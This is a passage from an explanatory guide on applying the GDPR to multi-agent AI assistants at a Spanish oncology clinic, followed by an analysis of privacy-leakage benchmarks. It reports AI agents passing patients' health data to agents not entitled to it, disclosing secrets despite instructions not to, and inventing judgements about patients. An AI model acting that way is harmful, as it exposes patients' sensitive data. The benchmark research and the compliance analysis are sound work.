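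The clinic can authorise each sub-processor individually or give a general authorisation. Under a general authorisation, the processor must actively tell the clinic about every planned change to its sub-processors and give it a chance to object. According to the EDPB, giving the clinic access to a list that the processor updates is not enough. Each sub-processor must accept the same data protection duties as the original processor, which is liable to the clinic if a sub-processor fails to meet them.

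These rules suit suppliers that change a few times a year but fit badly with services that choose a supplier for each call. If the clinic reached its model through a forwarding service such as OpenRouter, that service would be the processor and every model company it might forward to would be a sub-processor. To comply, the clinic would have to restrict the service to companies it had approved. A fallback model from a second company raises the same issue. If the clinic sets it up, the clinic needs a second contract. If the main provider sets it up, the second company is a sub-processor.

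Tool servers can add another company to the data flow. If a calendar company runs its own MCP server, the clinic's existing contract may cover it. If a third party runs the server and passes bookings on to the calendar company, the clinic needs to know whom that third party is working for.

### When a model call sends data abroad

Chapter V of the GDPR restricts transfers of personal data out of the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). A transfer happens when an organisation subject to the GDPR sends personal data, or makes it available, to a separate organisation outside the area. If the clinic calls a model run by a company in the United States, every call that contains a patient's name is a transfer.

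A transfer can occur even if the server is in the EU. Suppose the clinic contracts with a US company's Irish subsidiary, which runs the model in Dublin. The call itself is not a transfer, but letting engineers at the US parent read the prompts is. The EDPB notes that if the clinic's instructions do not allow transfers, the processor may not use a sub-processor outside the EU or have one of its own non-EU divisions process the data.

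A lawful transfer usually relies on either an adequacy decision or a safeguard between the parties. In an adequacy decision, the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data well enough. The most common safeguard is the Commission's standard contractual clauses for transfers, which are different from the standard clauses for Article 28 contracts despite their nearly identical names.

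The adequacy decision for the United States, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework of 2023, covers only companies that have joined it. The Court of Justice struck down both of its predecessors, but the EU's General Court upheld the current framework in September 2025 (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*). Philippe Latombe, the French member of parliament who brought the case, has appealed to the Court of Justice.

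A more serious challenge came on 29 June 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss, without cause, members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the framework. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, noyb, the campaign group of the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, argues that EU treaty law requires independent oversight and that the adequacy decision refers to the FTC 259 times. The group wants the Commission to withdraw the decision.

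EU and US officials do not share the doubts about the Data Privacy Framework, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026). A US official said in November that the FTC could still enforce the commitments companies had made. A Commission official said that the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data, and did not affect other transfer tools. But campaigners are not the only ones with doubts, since the EDPB had asked the Commission in July to review the framework. Schrems was drafting a new challenge but had not yet filed it.

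The framework had more than 3,700 participants in November 2026 and remains valid until the Commission withdraws it or the Court annuls it. Therefore, noyb's statement that the framework's structure "has just collapsed" is wrong about the current law, though it may prove correct later.

The clinic can rely on the framework today if its provider has joined, but it should also have the standard clauses signed and ready. noyb also objects that the US body that hears surveillance complaints rests on an executive order, which the president can change. Even with the clauses, exporters would have to reassess US law if that protection disappeared. The AEPD advises redesigning agents whose transfers lack proper guarantees, or choosing another kind. For oncology patients, a provider that runs the model in the EU, with no access from outside it, is the safer choice from the start.

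## Checking each use of the data against the GDPR's principles

Once the clinic has mapped where the patient's data goes and established who is legally responsible for each flow, it still has to decide whether each use is lawful by checking it against the principles in Article 5. Agents make each principle harder to meet in a different way, so each needs its own check. Storage limitation depends mostly on retention settings, and confidentiality mostly on resistance to attack. Later sections cover both.

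### Purpose limitation

Article 5 requires purposes that are "specified, explicit and legitimate". Builders often give an agent a goal like "help the patient with anything related to the visit", which specifies very little. The model then generates subtasks, and a subtask can introduce a purpose that nobody chose. Suppose the scheduling agent finds three cancelled bookings and saves a note that the patient is unreliable. The agent doesn't need that judgement to move an appointment, and the note could affect how the assistant treats the patient for years.

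Long-term memory makes this kind of drift more likely. The AEPD gives the example of a customer service agent that stores past complaints to answer new ones better. One customer's data then helps resolve another's case, and the controller has to ask whether the memory needs to identify anybody. The AEPD also recommends separate memory for each purpose, so that a password supplied for one task cannot turn up in another.

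Using data for a new purpose can be lawful. To decide whether it is, the controller must weigh the factors in Article 6(4), which include the link between the old and new purposes, the context of collection, the nature of the data, the consequences for the person, and the safeguards. The claims agent fails this test when it reuses a bank account number to chase an unpaid bill, because the patient supplied the number to receive a refund.

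The clinic can check its application by taking the trace of a test run and writing the stated purpose beside every tool call and memory entry. The clinic has three purposes: moving appointments, filing travel claims and finding faults. The three tool calls in the example serve these purposes, and so does a note that the patient prefers mornings. The note about unreliability serves none of them. The clinic can prevent such notes by letting agents save only a short list of preferences, not free text.

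### Training on what agents read

Regulators have objected more strongly to model training than to any other new purpose for data. Ireland's Data Protection Commission published its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* on 4 December 2026. The commission is the lead EU authority for many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. Several of these companies had planned to train models on private messages that their agents or similar tools could reach, and have now committed not to. The commission calls such training a serious intrusion that does not comply with the GDPR. Several companies also committed to the commission not to train on special category data, and talks on that continue.

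The statement names no companies and is not a formal decision, so no court has tested the commission's reasoning. It also concerns training, not whether agents may read messages. Still, a provider would struggle to defend training on an oncology clinic's prompts after the statement.

A provider that wanted to train on those prompts would need a legal ground under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9. For Article 6, it might claim a legitimate interest, which must be clear, require the processing, and not be outweighed by the interests and rights of the people concerned. But Article 9 has no exception for legitimate interests. In practice that leaves explicit consent, which patients must be able to refuse without losing the assistant. The clinic has no reason to ask sick people for that consent, which is another argument for a contract that rules out training.

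Reading prompts to detect misuse is harder to judge. The AEPD accepts legitimate interest as a ground for security processing that is necessary and proportionate, but the provider still needs an Article 9 exception when the prompts contain health data. The simplest arrangement is for the provider to run these checks as a processor on the clinic's instructions, as part of the clinic's duty to keep the data secure. If the provider insists on running them for its own purposes, the clinic should ask which Article 9 exception it relies on.

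### Data minimisation

The allowed sets already deal with the most obvious problem, that agents pass whole records to one another. But an allowed set covers what an agent needs over a whole run, and a single call usually needs less.

The AEPD illustrates this with the task of checking whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. An agent could download and search the list, which exposes every other guest, or it could ask the organiser about that employee alone. The AEPD adds that a human assistant would face the same choice, so the result depends on how the controller designs the task.

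The clinic can therefore check whether each call could send or return less data. When the claims agent first asks the insurer whether the policy covers the trip, it needs to identify the policyholder, but it doesn't need to send the bank account number until it submits the claim. The calendar service should return free slots without naming the patients in the occupied ones. With those two changes, the clinic's tools pass the minimisation test. The model provider still receives more data than it needs, which a later section on masking addresses.

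### Health data that minimisation does not remove

After this trimming, the scheduling agent still holds a name, a phone number and the time of an appointment at an oncology clinic, which together count as health data.

In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23), decided in October 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a customer's name, delivery address and choice of medicine are health data. A German pharmacist had sold pharmacy-only, non-prescription medicines through Amazon, and a competitor sued, arguing that the pharmacist needed customers' explicit consent to process health data. The Court held that it was enough that someone could deduce something about a person's health from the order, even if the deduction was uncertain and the customer might be buying for somebody else.

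The Court ruled against the advice of its Advocate General, Szpunar, who had argued that such orders allow only hypothetical conclusions about anyone's health. The Court's broad reading is also awkward because a taxi ride to a hospital or a search for wheelchair ramps could count as health data too. But the clinic's data is easier to classify as health data than the pharmacist's. People often buy cold remedies for their families, whereas a named patient with a slot at an oncology clinic almost certainly has cancer, has had it, or is being checked for it.

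Every company on the clinic's map therefore receives health data: the model provider, the calendar company, the logging company and the insurer. The clinic cannot tell its suppliers that they handle only contact details. Deleting the diagnosis field was still worthwhile, because "oncology patient" reveals much less than a named tumour and a drug list.

It can weaken the inference. If a general hospital held the calendar account and the entry read "Building C, 10:00", the calendar company would learn little. This only partly solves the problem, because the insurance claim has to show where the patient travelled.

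Agents can also create sensitive data that nobody gave them. The AEPD warns that an uncontrolled chain of reasoning may produce new categories of data about a person, including special categories, in breach of Article 9. When the clinic reviews its traces, it should look for conclusions about patients as well as copied fields. A line such as "patient is probably too ill to travel alone" is health data even if it's wrong.

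### A ground and an exception for each use

According to the AEPD, if an agent takes over a job from an administrator and uses the same data and services, the original legal ground still covers it. Additional processing needs its own ground, and health data also needs an Article 9 exception. The table applies this to the clinic, assuming it is private.

| Use | Ground under Article 6 | Exception under Article 9 | Result |
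|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the appointment | Contract with the patient | Providing or managing care, under professional secrecy | Passes |
| Filing the travel claim | Consent | Explicit consent | Passes once the patient confirms a screen that names the insurer and the fields |
| Keeping full traces to find faults | Legitimate interest | None that clearly fits | Fails until the traces omit patients' data |
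| Training the provider's models | Legitimate interest, at most | Explicit consent | Fails, because the clinic has no reason to seek consent |

Builders are most likely to get the third row wrong. Legitimate interest is a reasonable ground for ordinary debugging logs, so a team that moves from online retail to health care may not notice that it is no longer enough. The clinic could argue that finding faults is part of managing a health service, but it is easier to log only step names, times and error codes.

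Having a valid legal basis for processing data does not allow an agent to make every decision alone. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The AEPD considers an effect significant if it seriously changes a person's circumstances or choices, is lasting, or excludes people. If such a decision is based on health data, the GDPR allows it only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

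Moving a routine check-up by a week falls well below this threshold, but delaying chemotherapy by a week might meet it. The clinic's staff should therefore mark which appointments the assistant may move. The scheduling agent then needs only a yes-or-no flag, and can refer the other appointments to a nurse without seeing the diagnosis.

### Transparency

Article 13 requires the clinic to tell patients, when it collects their data, who will receive it. The notice may list categories of recipients, such as "IT suppliers", but the AEPD wants controllers to identify any additional recipients that an agent brings in. The clinic can't do this if the agent picks its own services at run time, because the clinic won't know in advance which companies the agent will use. The closed tool list from the previous section also solves this problem, because the clinic can name all four companies and show patients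 the list before their first message.

Patients can also ask afterwards who received their data. In *Österreichische Post* (C-154/21), the Court of Justice held in 2023 that a person who requests access to their data is entitled to know who actually received it, unless the controller cannot identify the recipients or the request is excessive. When an application sends data to different companies on different runs, a general list of suppliers does not answer that request. The clinic needs a record of which companies received each patient's data, and it can test this by trying to produce the record for the invented patient.

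People who never dealt with the agent are a harder problem. The Data Protection Commission points out that people who write to someone whose agent can read the inbox probably do not know the agent exists. At the clinic, too, a patient might paste in a message from a daughter who cannot drive that week because of her own surgery, and the daughter's health data would go straight to the model provider.

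Article 14 requires controllers to inform people whose data they obtained from someone else, normally within a month. Controllers are exempt if this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but they must then protect the person in other ways, such as by publishing the information. The exemption probably applies to the daughter, because the clinic would have to collect her contact details just to tell her. The clinic gets a qualified pass here. It should publish a notice for third parties, ask patients not to paste in other people's messages, and drop such text from later calls.

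The clinic's staff are entitled to information too. The AEPD notes that an agent's logs can build up a detailed profile of the employees who use it.

### Accuracy

When an agent acts on wrong data, the next agent acts on the result, so the error spreads further than it would in an ordinary database. The AEPD calls these compounding errors. In its example, an agent writes a poor database query, receives incomplete data, treats the data as complete and draws wrong conclusions about a person.

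Even a small error rate per step adds up over a run. If each step is correct with probability *p*, and errors are independent and never corrected, all *n* steps of a run are correct with probability *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.99, the clinic's eight model calls all succeed about 92% of the time, and a run of 50 calls only about 61% of the time. Real agents can do better, because they sometimes notice a failed step and repeat it, or worse, because an error that reaches long-term memory becomes an input to later runs.

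Suppose the assistant moves the appointment to 21 May, but the claims agent submits the claim with the old date. The insurer now holds a false record and may refuse to pay. When the clinic corrects its own copy, Article 19 requires it to tell each recipient, including the insurer, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

The check is to compare every value in a tool call with its source. Ordinary code can do this, and it can also fill in the values itself so that no model retypes a bank account number. At the clinic, the name, ID number and bank account number can come directly from the record, and the new date from the calendar's reply. The assistant can still misread what the patient wrote, such as whether "the following week" includes the Saturday. Showing the patient the new date before the claim goes out should catch most of these mistakes.

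### Accountability

A controller can use a test of conventional software as proof of compliance because the program will behave the same way next time. An agent may act differently on the same request. The AEPD notes that a single different token or a delayed reply from a service can change the agent's whole plan. An audit before launch is therefore weaker evidence of compliance for an agent than for conventional software.

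The AEPD blames this on poor control of an agent's sources, software versions and memory, and recommends recording inputs, intermediate data and random settings so that the controller can replay a decision. This is good advice for a clinic that runs its own model, but a clinic that rents one should not count on an exact replay, because the provider can change its hardware or retire the model.

Repeated testing is a more realistic form of evidence. The clinic can send the invented patient's request many times and compare the recipients and fields in each run with the map. If 20 runs all match, the clinic can rule out, at 95% confidence, only faults that occur in more than about 14% of runs. Lowering that threshold to 1% takes about 300 matching runs, and the result applies only to requests similar to the tested one.

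Accountability can conflict with minimisation, because the most complete evidence of what an agent did is a copy of everything it saw. The AEPD therefore describes logs as both a safeguard and a risk. For most purposes, the clinic can record that the claims agent sent the fields "name, national ID number, appointment time, bank account number" to the insurer at 10:42, without storing their values. If it keeps such a log and repeats its test, the clinic meets the accountability principle.

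### Records and impact assessments

Two documents hold most of this evidence. The first is the record of processing activities, for which Article 30 prescribes the contents:

- the controller's name and contact details, and those of any joint controller and data protection officer;
- the purposes of the processing;
- the categories of people and of personal data;
- the categories of recipients, including those outside the EU;
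- transfers abroad, with the countries and, in some cases, the safeguards;
- where possible, the time limits for erasing each category of data;
- where possible, a general description of the security measures.

The clinic presumably kept a record of its processing activities before it introduced the assistant. The AEPD expects controllers to update this record when agents replace older means of processing. The entries most likely to change are data categories, recipients, transfers, retention periods and security measures, and the clinic's data map already covers nearly all of them.

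The second document is a data protection impact assessment, which Article 35 requires before any processing that is likely to result in a high risk to people. Large-scale processing of special category data is one of the GDPR's examples of such processing. The AEPD does not think using agents always requires an assessment, but says controllers should review an existing one when they introduce agents. A clinic that routes thousands of cancer patients' requests through a new technology should assume it needs an assessment.

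Article 35 sets four minimum contents. At the clinic, they could look like this:

| Required content | At the clinic |
|---|---|
| A systematic description of the processing and its purposes | The data map, with the step-by-step trace |
| An assessment of necessity and proportionality | Why each agent needs its fields, and why an online booking form would not do the job |
| An assessment of the risks to people | An employer learns of a cancer diagnosis; a patient misses treatment because of a wrong date |
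| The measures that address those risks | Allowed sets, a closed tool list, confirmation screens and the technical safeguards in later sections |

In the necessity row, the clinic would need to show what the assistant adds if most patients only want to move an appointment, since a web form can do that without a language model. If a high risk remains after all the measures, Article 36 requires the clinic to consult the AEPD before it starts processing the data.

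Regulators increasingly look at these documents before a product launches. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) covers five years of supervising AI products through a voluntary process, separate from formal investigations. This process lets the regulator influence a design before any processing begins. The number of AI cases rose sharply over that time, partly because of generative AI. The report groups its observations under transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions.

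These cases involved multinational companies, and a Spanish clinic answers to a different authority, but the headings are still a useful list of questions to prepare for. Two of them are easy to forget. Patients may object to any processing based on legitimate interest, so the clinic must be able to exclude an individual patient from it. If the clinic treats children, a parent will often be typing for them.

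### Whether agents and the GDPR are compatible

The clinic has passed most of these checks after some changes to its design, but some scholars doubt that agents in general can. Fenwick, Jurcys and Minssen (2026), in *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law*, see a "profound and growing mismatch" for two reasons. First, they argue, agents draw on so much context that the line between personal and non-personal data collapses. Second, consent and purpose limitation become "functionally obsolete" because nobody can determine beforehand what an autonomous agent will intend.

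Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) warns that agents can bring problems such as extra recipients, new purposes and longer retention. It attributes these problems to the type of system, its configuration and the measures around it, and considers none of them inherent to agents. On this view, the legal analysis is the same as for a human assistant.

The AEPD goes further and argues that agents can reduce processing. An agent that visits websites on an employee's behalf can keep those sites from tracking the employee. An agent can also use sensitive data that a task requires without staff seeing it, or hide details that might bias the person reviewing a decision. At the clinic, a receptionist would no longer need to open a patient's record to move an appointment.

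The AEPD has the better argument on purpose limitation. The GDPR requires the controller to specify a purpose, and that purpose can stay the same even when the agent's plan is unpredictable. An employer doesn't know which websites a human travel booker will visit either, but the purpose is still to book the trip. The unpredictability does make it harder for the controller to say in advance which data the task will need and who will receive it. This is a problem for minimisation and transparency, and limiting the agent to a fixed list of tools does much to solve it.

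The comparison with a human assistant also has limits because, unlike a receptionist, an agent with a rented model sends a copy of the file to another company each time it works out its next step. So the clinic gains privacy at the front desk but adds a recipient that sees nearly everything. The Data Protection Commission describes agents' access to private messages as being on an "unprecedented scale".

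*Lindenapotheke* suggests that the law's line between personal and non-personal data can cope with inference, though this means treating more and more data as sensitive. Fenwick and colleagues may be right about whether that is workable.

The mismatch matters less when a controller can restrict an agent and still have something useful. The clinic can do this because its assistant does only two things. A general assistant with access to a mailbox, a browser and a payment card is useful because nobody has limited its tasks, so the scholars' worry is serious there.

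### The Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus would change some of the rules the clinic has just applied. The Commission's original proposal included a new article letting companies rely on legitimate interest to process personal data for AI. The member states, which negotiate through the Council, initially rejected the article. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported the rejection in their April 2026 draft, and Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) found the article still deleted in the draft of 21 May.

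By 21 October it was back, as Article 88bis of the Council's agreed position. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, describes the main changes:

- Legitimate interest may serve as the ground for developing and operating AI systems, without consent. The balancing test still applies, and people may object whatever the legal ground.
- Health data and other special categories may appear in training data only incidentally. A company that finds them must delete them or, if it cannot, keep them out of outputs and away from third parties.
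- A separate article deals with pseudonymised data, which a later section covers.
- Controllers would report a data breach to the authority only if it is likely to cause a high risk, and would have 96 hours instead of 72.

Critics dispute how much protection is left. In *AI* (2026), noyb argues that companies would automatically have an overriding interest in anything they do "in the context of AI", and that the listed safeguards add nothing because they already apply. Schrems calls it "digital expropriation". Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that other campaigners speak of a blanket permission. In LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026), a coalition urges lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights to simplification.

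noyb is right that the safeguards are not new, but "automatically" goes too far if the balancing test survives, as Cornelißen reports. The more realistic worry is that companies and courts would read the article as a sign that the balance usually favours AI.

*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia opposed the position in the vote, although noyb counts Germany among the supporters of the AI article. Both may be true, since Germany's reported objections concerned cookie rules, trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment.

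The European Parliament has to agree on its own position before talks with the Council can start. noyb analysed more than 1,000 proposed amendments for its *Ranking* (2026). Rudl expected a position in February 2027, but that date now looks doubtful. A split in the largest party group, the EPP, has halted Parliament's negotiations, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a notice dated 7 December 2026 from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv.

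Even if the Council's text became law unchanged, it would probably not let a provider train on the clinic's prompts. The exemption covers sensitive data that ends up in a training set by accident, and an oncology clinic intentionally includes health data in its prompts.

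## Measuring how much leaks when nobody attacks

The clinic's table lists which agent may hold which field, but it does not stop a model from putting a diagnosis into a message to the wrong recipient. A leak test measures how often this happens. The clinic runs the assistant on invented patients, records everything the agents send, and counts the values that reach a recipient not allowed to have them. Nobody attacks the application during the test, so every leak comes from an agent doing ordinary work.

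### How to run a leak test

Tracing one invented patient was enough to find the recipients. Measuring a leak rate takes many different requests and a way to recognise a secret that an agent has reworded. The method behind *AgentLeak* comes down to six steps:

1. List the secret fields. A typical scenario in the benchmark has 29, of which the task needs three.
2. Write the allowed set. El Yagoubi and colleagues had two experts rate each field from 1 ("definitely not required") to 4 ("definitely required") and allowed only fields that both rated 3 or higher. At the clinic, a nurse and an administrator could do this.
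3. Plant the secrets in three forms: unique marker strings, fake numbers in a valid format, and facts in ordinary prose.
4. Send the requests and record every channel on the data map.
5. Run a detector over each recorded text and compare what it finds with the allowed set.
6. Check whether the application completed the task, because an agent that sends nothing leaks nothing.

Formally, let *V* be the set of secret fields, *A* the allowed set, and *C* the set of channels. A run leaks if there is a field *v* that belongs to *V* but not to *A*, and a channel *c* in *C*, such that

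sim(*v*, content(*c*)) > τ

Here sim scores how strongly the text in the channel discloses the field, and the tester counts a disclosure when the score exceeds τ.

With a single allowed set for the whole task, this formula would not count sending the bank account number to the scheduling agent as a leak, because the task needs that number. El Yagoubi and colleagues say they apply the policy to each channel separately. The clinic should go further and replace *A* with *A*(*r*), the allowed set of the recipient *r*. Suppose the coordinator tells the scheduling agent, "Move Ana Ruiz to next week, she is still weak from the last infusion." The name is allowed, but the second half of the sentence discloses treatment, so the run leaks even though that half doesn't repeat any field of the record word for word.

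The measured leak rate depends on what agents ask each other and how long they talk. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, scripted conversations of up to 20 turns between agents. When one agent asked another to confirm a particular value, the secret leaked in 26% of those turns, compared with less than 3% for any other kind of turn. Most of the conversations that leaked first did so by the third turn, but about a fifth first leaked after the tenth. The clinic's test should therefore include some long runs, and some in which a worker asks a question like "Is this the patient on chemotherapy?"

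### What the detector catches

The detector in *AgentLeak* has three tiers. The first searches for the marker strings. The second looks for known formats, such as card numbers with a valid checksum. The third uses a separate language model, a judge, to decide whether the text discloses the secret in different words. On 1,000 hand-labelled pieces of text, the marker search found 8% of the leaks, the first two tiers together found 18%, and all three found 93%.

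The full detector also flagged 4.8% of the harmless texts. That is tolerable when leaks are common, but less so once the clinic has fixed most of them. If 10 of 1,000 messages contain leaks, the detector will flag about nine of those and about 48 harmless ones, so only about one flagged message in six contains a leak. Somebody has to read the flagged messages before the clinic reports a leak rate.

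El Yagoubi and colleagues call their leak rates lower bounds because the judge misses some leaks, but that ignores false alarms, which push the rates up. Still, an expert who reviewed 100 of the detected leaks agreed with 94, so the rates are probably about right for the scenarios they tested.

The threshold does not carry over from one test to another. El Yagoubi and colleagues chose 0.72 after labelling 200 pieces of text by hand. When Ogundoyin and Ikram reused the same scenarios with different models, 0.50 worked better, missing 6% of the leaks in their labelled sample compared with 19% at 0.72. The clinic needs its own labelled sample in Spanish, since both teams calibrated their judges on English text.

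### What AgentLeak found

El Yagoubi and colleagues wrote 1,000 scenarios, 250 each for health care, finance, law and corporate work, and ran them on five models. In each of the 4,979 usable runs, a single agent and a coordinator with one worker separately did the same task. The single agents leaked in 43.2% of their final outputs. With two agents, final outputs leaked in 27.2% of runs, messages between the agents in 68.8%, and shared memory in 46.7%. At least one of these three channels leaked in 68.9% of the two-agent runs.

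The paper's best-known claim is that audits of the final output alone "miss 41.7% of violations". That figure is 68.9 minus 27.2, which is a share of all runs, including those that leaked nothing. As a share of the runs that leaked, it is about 60%, so the claim understates the problem. The share also varies a great deal by model:

| Model | Final output leaked | Messages leaked | Leaking runs that an output check misses |
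|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% | 61% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% | 51% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.2% | 75.3% | 45% |

The last column is calculated from the paper's rates. An output check misses the most for the two models with the cleanest final answers. Checking the messages would have caught nearly every leaking run, since 68.8% of runs leaked in messages and 68.9% leaked in any channel. If the clinic can monitor only one of these channels, it should choose the messages.

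It is less clear that two agents leak more than one. El Yagoubi and colleagues conclude that exposure rises 1.6-fold, from 43.2% with one agent to 68.9% with two, but they counted only the single agent's final output. Single agents also call tools and write logs, and in a smaller sample of 100 scenarios per model, tool inputs alone leaked in 62% to 86% of cases. The two-agent system's lower rate in final outputs may not come from dividing the work. The researchers acknowledge that the coordinator received a more structured prompt, which could have made its answers terser.

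Half the scenarios also contain an attack, but excluding them hardly changes the leak rates, which are then 26.6% for final outputs, 69.3% for messages and 46.4% for memory. In a separate test of four agent frameworks without attacks, messages leaked in only 28% to 35% of cases. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the difference to attacks, but their own attack-free rate of 69.3% contradicts this. The difference must come from the scenarios or the test software, so a fair reading is that messages leaked in somewhere between 30% and 70% of attack-free runs.

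All five models date from 2024. The results also differ by sector, which is relevant to the clinic. In health care, 62.4% of runs had a clean final output but leaked data elsewhere, compared with 24.6% in corporate work.

### Is it a leak if the data stays inside?

Most of these leaks went from one agent to another within the same application. A developer could object that these are not leaks, since functions in ordinary software routinely pass whole records to one another. El Yagoubi and colleagues address this objection by distinguishing sharing more than the task needs, which breaks the minimisation rule, from the increased risk created by the extra copies and from an actual breach, in which data reaches someone with no right to it. Their benchmark measures oversharing, and they do not claim that every case is a breach.

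There are two reasons to count internal sharing when measuring leaks. A model may repeat anything in its context, whereas an ordinary software function that never reads the diagnosis field cannot mention it later. At the clinic, the messages between agents also reach the model provider and the logging company.

The benchmark's way of counting this leakage is harder to defend. Its formula exempts allowed fields, but another definition in the paper treats all secret data in internal channels as unauthorised. If the researchers applied that definition anywhere, a coordinator would count as leaking when it gave a worker a name the worker needed. The benchmark also records only whether a channel leaked, so one phone number counts as much as a complete medical history.

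The clinic can avoid both problems by counting field-recipient pairs. If it gave all three agents the whole record, 15 of the 24 pairs would be faults before any agent had sent a message. It should keep a separate count for outside companies, because a diagnosis in the calendar company's database is worse than one in the scheduling agent's context.

### What happens when an application grows

*AgentLeak* covers only pairs of agents. Ogundoyin and Ikram took 485 of its scenarios and ran each in six arrangements, with the same model (Qwen3-32B) and the same framework (LangGraph). In each scenario they tracked one secret. The agents they added had no permission to see it. These are the results without an attacker:

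| Arrangement | Agents | Runs in which an added agent received the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator and one worker | 2 | 0% |
| Coordinator and six workers | 7 | 35.3% |
| Peer-to-peer | 4 | 45.6% |
| Peer-to-peer | 7 | 44.1% |
| Peer-to-peer | 10 | 44.7% |
| Two-level hierarchy | 7 | 49.9% |

With an attacker inside the application, the rate for the hierarchy rose only to 52.2%, the highest in the study. The share of runs with a leak in any channel stayed between 60.6% and 62.8% throughout, so the larger applications leaked about as often as the pair, but the secret reached more places.

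The pair had no added agents and could only score zero, so the rise from 0% to 52.2% is less dramatic than it sounds. The more useful finding is that an agent received a secret it didn't need through routine messages in a third to a half of runs. Once there were four agents, adding more made little difference. The rates are nearly equal for peer-to-peer groups of four and ten, although the larger group has over seven times as many links. The measure counts a run once however many added agents received the secret, so it could miss a wider spread in the larger group.

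The absolute leak rates are less trustworthy than the comparisons between arrangements, which use the same tasks and the same detector. Ogundoyin and Ikram also report that the secret reached an unauthorised recipient in about 85% of runs, but by their definitions this figure should not exceed the share of runs with a leak in any channel, which was about 61%.

If the clinic added a third worker to check the tone of each confirmation, that agent would need only the fields in the confirmation. These results suggest that it would often receive more if the coordinator's model decided what to send.

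### Frameworks and newer models

The choice of framework mattered even more. Ogundoyin and Ikram ran the same 485 scenarios through eight frameworks and measured the share of recorded events, such as messages and tool calls, that disclosed the secret without permission. AutoGen had the highest rate, at 43.38%, and Google ADK the lowest, at 0.29%. LangChain, LangGraph and CrewAI were between 21% and 26%, while Semantic Kernel, LlamaIndex and the OpenAI Agents SDK were all below 0.7%. When the researchers repeated the test with more random output, the gap between the high and low groups remained, but the order of the four lowest frameworks changed, so those four are effectively tied.

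This evidence alone is not enough to choose a framework. Without task success rates for each framework, a low leak rate could mean that its agents shared carefully or that they did little. Agents in the low group also often got the secret wrong when they wrote it down, though the gap between the groups remained when the researchers counted only exact values. The OpenAI Agents SDK is in the low group even though it passes the whole history to the next agent by default. Its agents may have written little of the secret into new messages, or the recorded events may have missed the inherited history. The clinic should run its own test on the framework it plans to use.

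In the seven-agent hierarchy, some added agents could get the secret only through an intermediary. With AutoGen, where each agent has to repeat a value for the next one to see it, the secret reached an added agent in 2.8% of runs with only an indirect path, compared with 34.0% of runs with a direct one. With LangGraph, where agents read from a shared state, the figures were 60.3% for indirect paths and 55.9% for direct ones. This suggests that distance between agents protected the secret only when the framework did not pass it along automatically.

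The researchers then repeated the topology test under LangGraph with three other models. Across the arrangements with added agents, the secret reached at least one added agent in 57% to 66% of runs with GPT-5-mini, 21% to 24% with Llama-3.3-70B, and 9% to 12% with Gemini-3.7-Flash. GPT-5-mini leaked more often than the 2024 Llama model, so newer models did not always leak less.

Gemini's average also combines very different rates for different kinds of data. In the hierarchy, Gemini forwarded structured identifiers, such as phone and account numbers, in at most 3.7% of cases, but internal notes in 36.4% and criminal history in 63.6%. A clinic that tested only for ID numbers would give such a model a good score even if it passed on the sentence about the infusion.

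### Writing to a machine instead of a person

Messages between agents leak more than final answers, perhaps partly because models are less careful when the reader is a machine. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *The Interlocutor Effect*, tested this by giving a model the same record, privacy policy and request, and changing one sentence that described the recipient. They collected 3,464 responses from four models. Among plain-text responses, 83.3% leaked when the recipient was a person and 94.8% leaked when it was an AI agent. In the health care scenarios, the rate rose from 59.0% to 83.0%.

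The starting point was high because the requests were designed to draw out secrets, and some were adversarial. With ordinary requests, the leak rate was 12%. So the study is better evidence of a difference between recipients than of how much leaks in practice.

A follow-up with GPT-4o on 100 scenarios suggests that models may disclose more to any technical-sounding recipient, not just to machines. It added a third recipient, a human software engineer in a data-processing workflow. On average the model disclosed 4.2 fields to an ordinary person, 4.8 to the engineer and 5.0 to the agent. Both increases over the ordinary person were statistically significant, but the difference between the engineer and the agent was not. The headline increase of "up to 23 percentage points" comes from Llama 3.3 70B, the only model for which a controlled follow-up found no significant effect.

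The average gap between recipients almost disappeared when models had to answer in JSON, a structured data format: 82.6% for people and 83.1% for agents. But JSON doesn't reliably close the gap for individual models. Under JSON, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still leaked about ten points more to agents than to people, while Llama leaked about ten points less. A fixed message format is still useful at the clinic because it can leave out the fields a worker doesn't need.

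### When the secret would help

In *AgentLeak*, an agent could leave out the secret and still do the job. Negotiation is harder, because the private facts are often the reason for a party's position. Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues (2025), in *MAGPIE*, built 200 negotiation tasks for three to seven agents, each with its own private information, and let them talk for up to ten rounds. Another model then read the transcript and judged whether each private item had become fully or partly inferable. The table gives the percentage of private items that leaked:

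| Model | Not told what was private | Told not to disclose it | Fully disclosed despite the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% | 10.1% |
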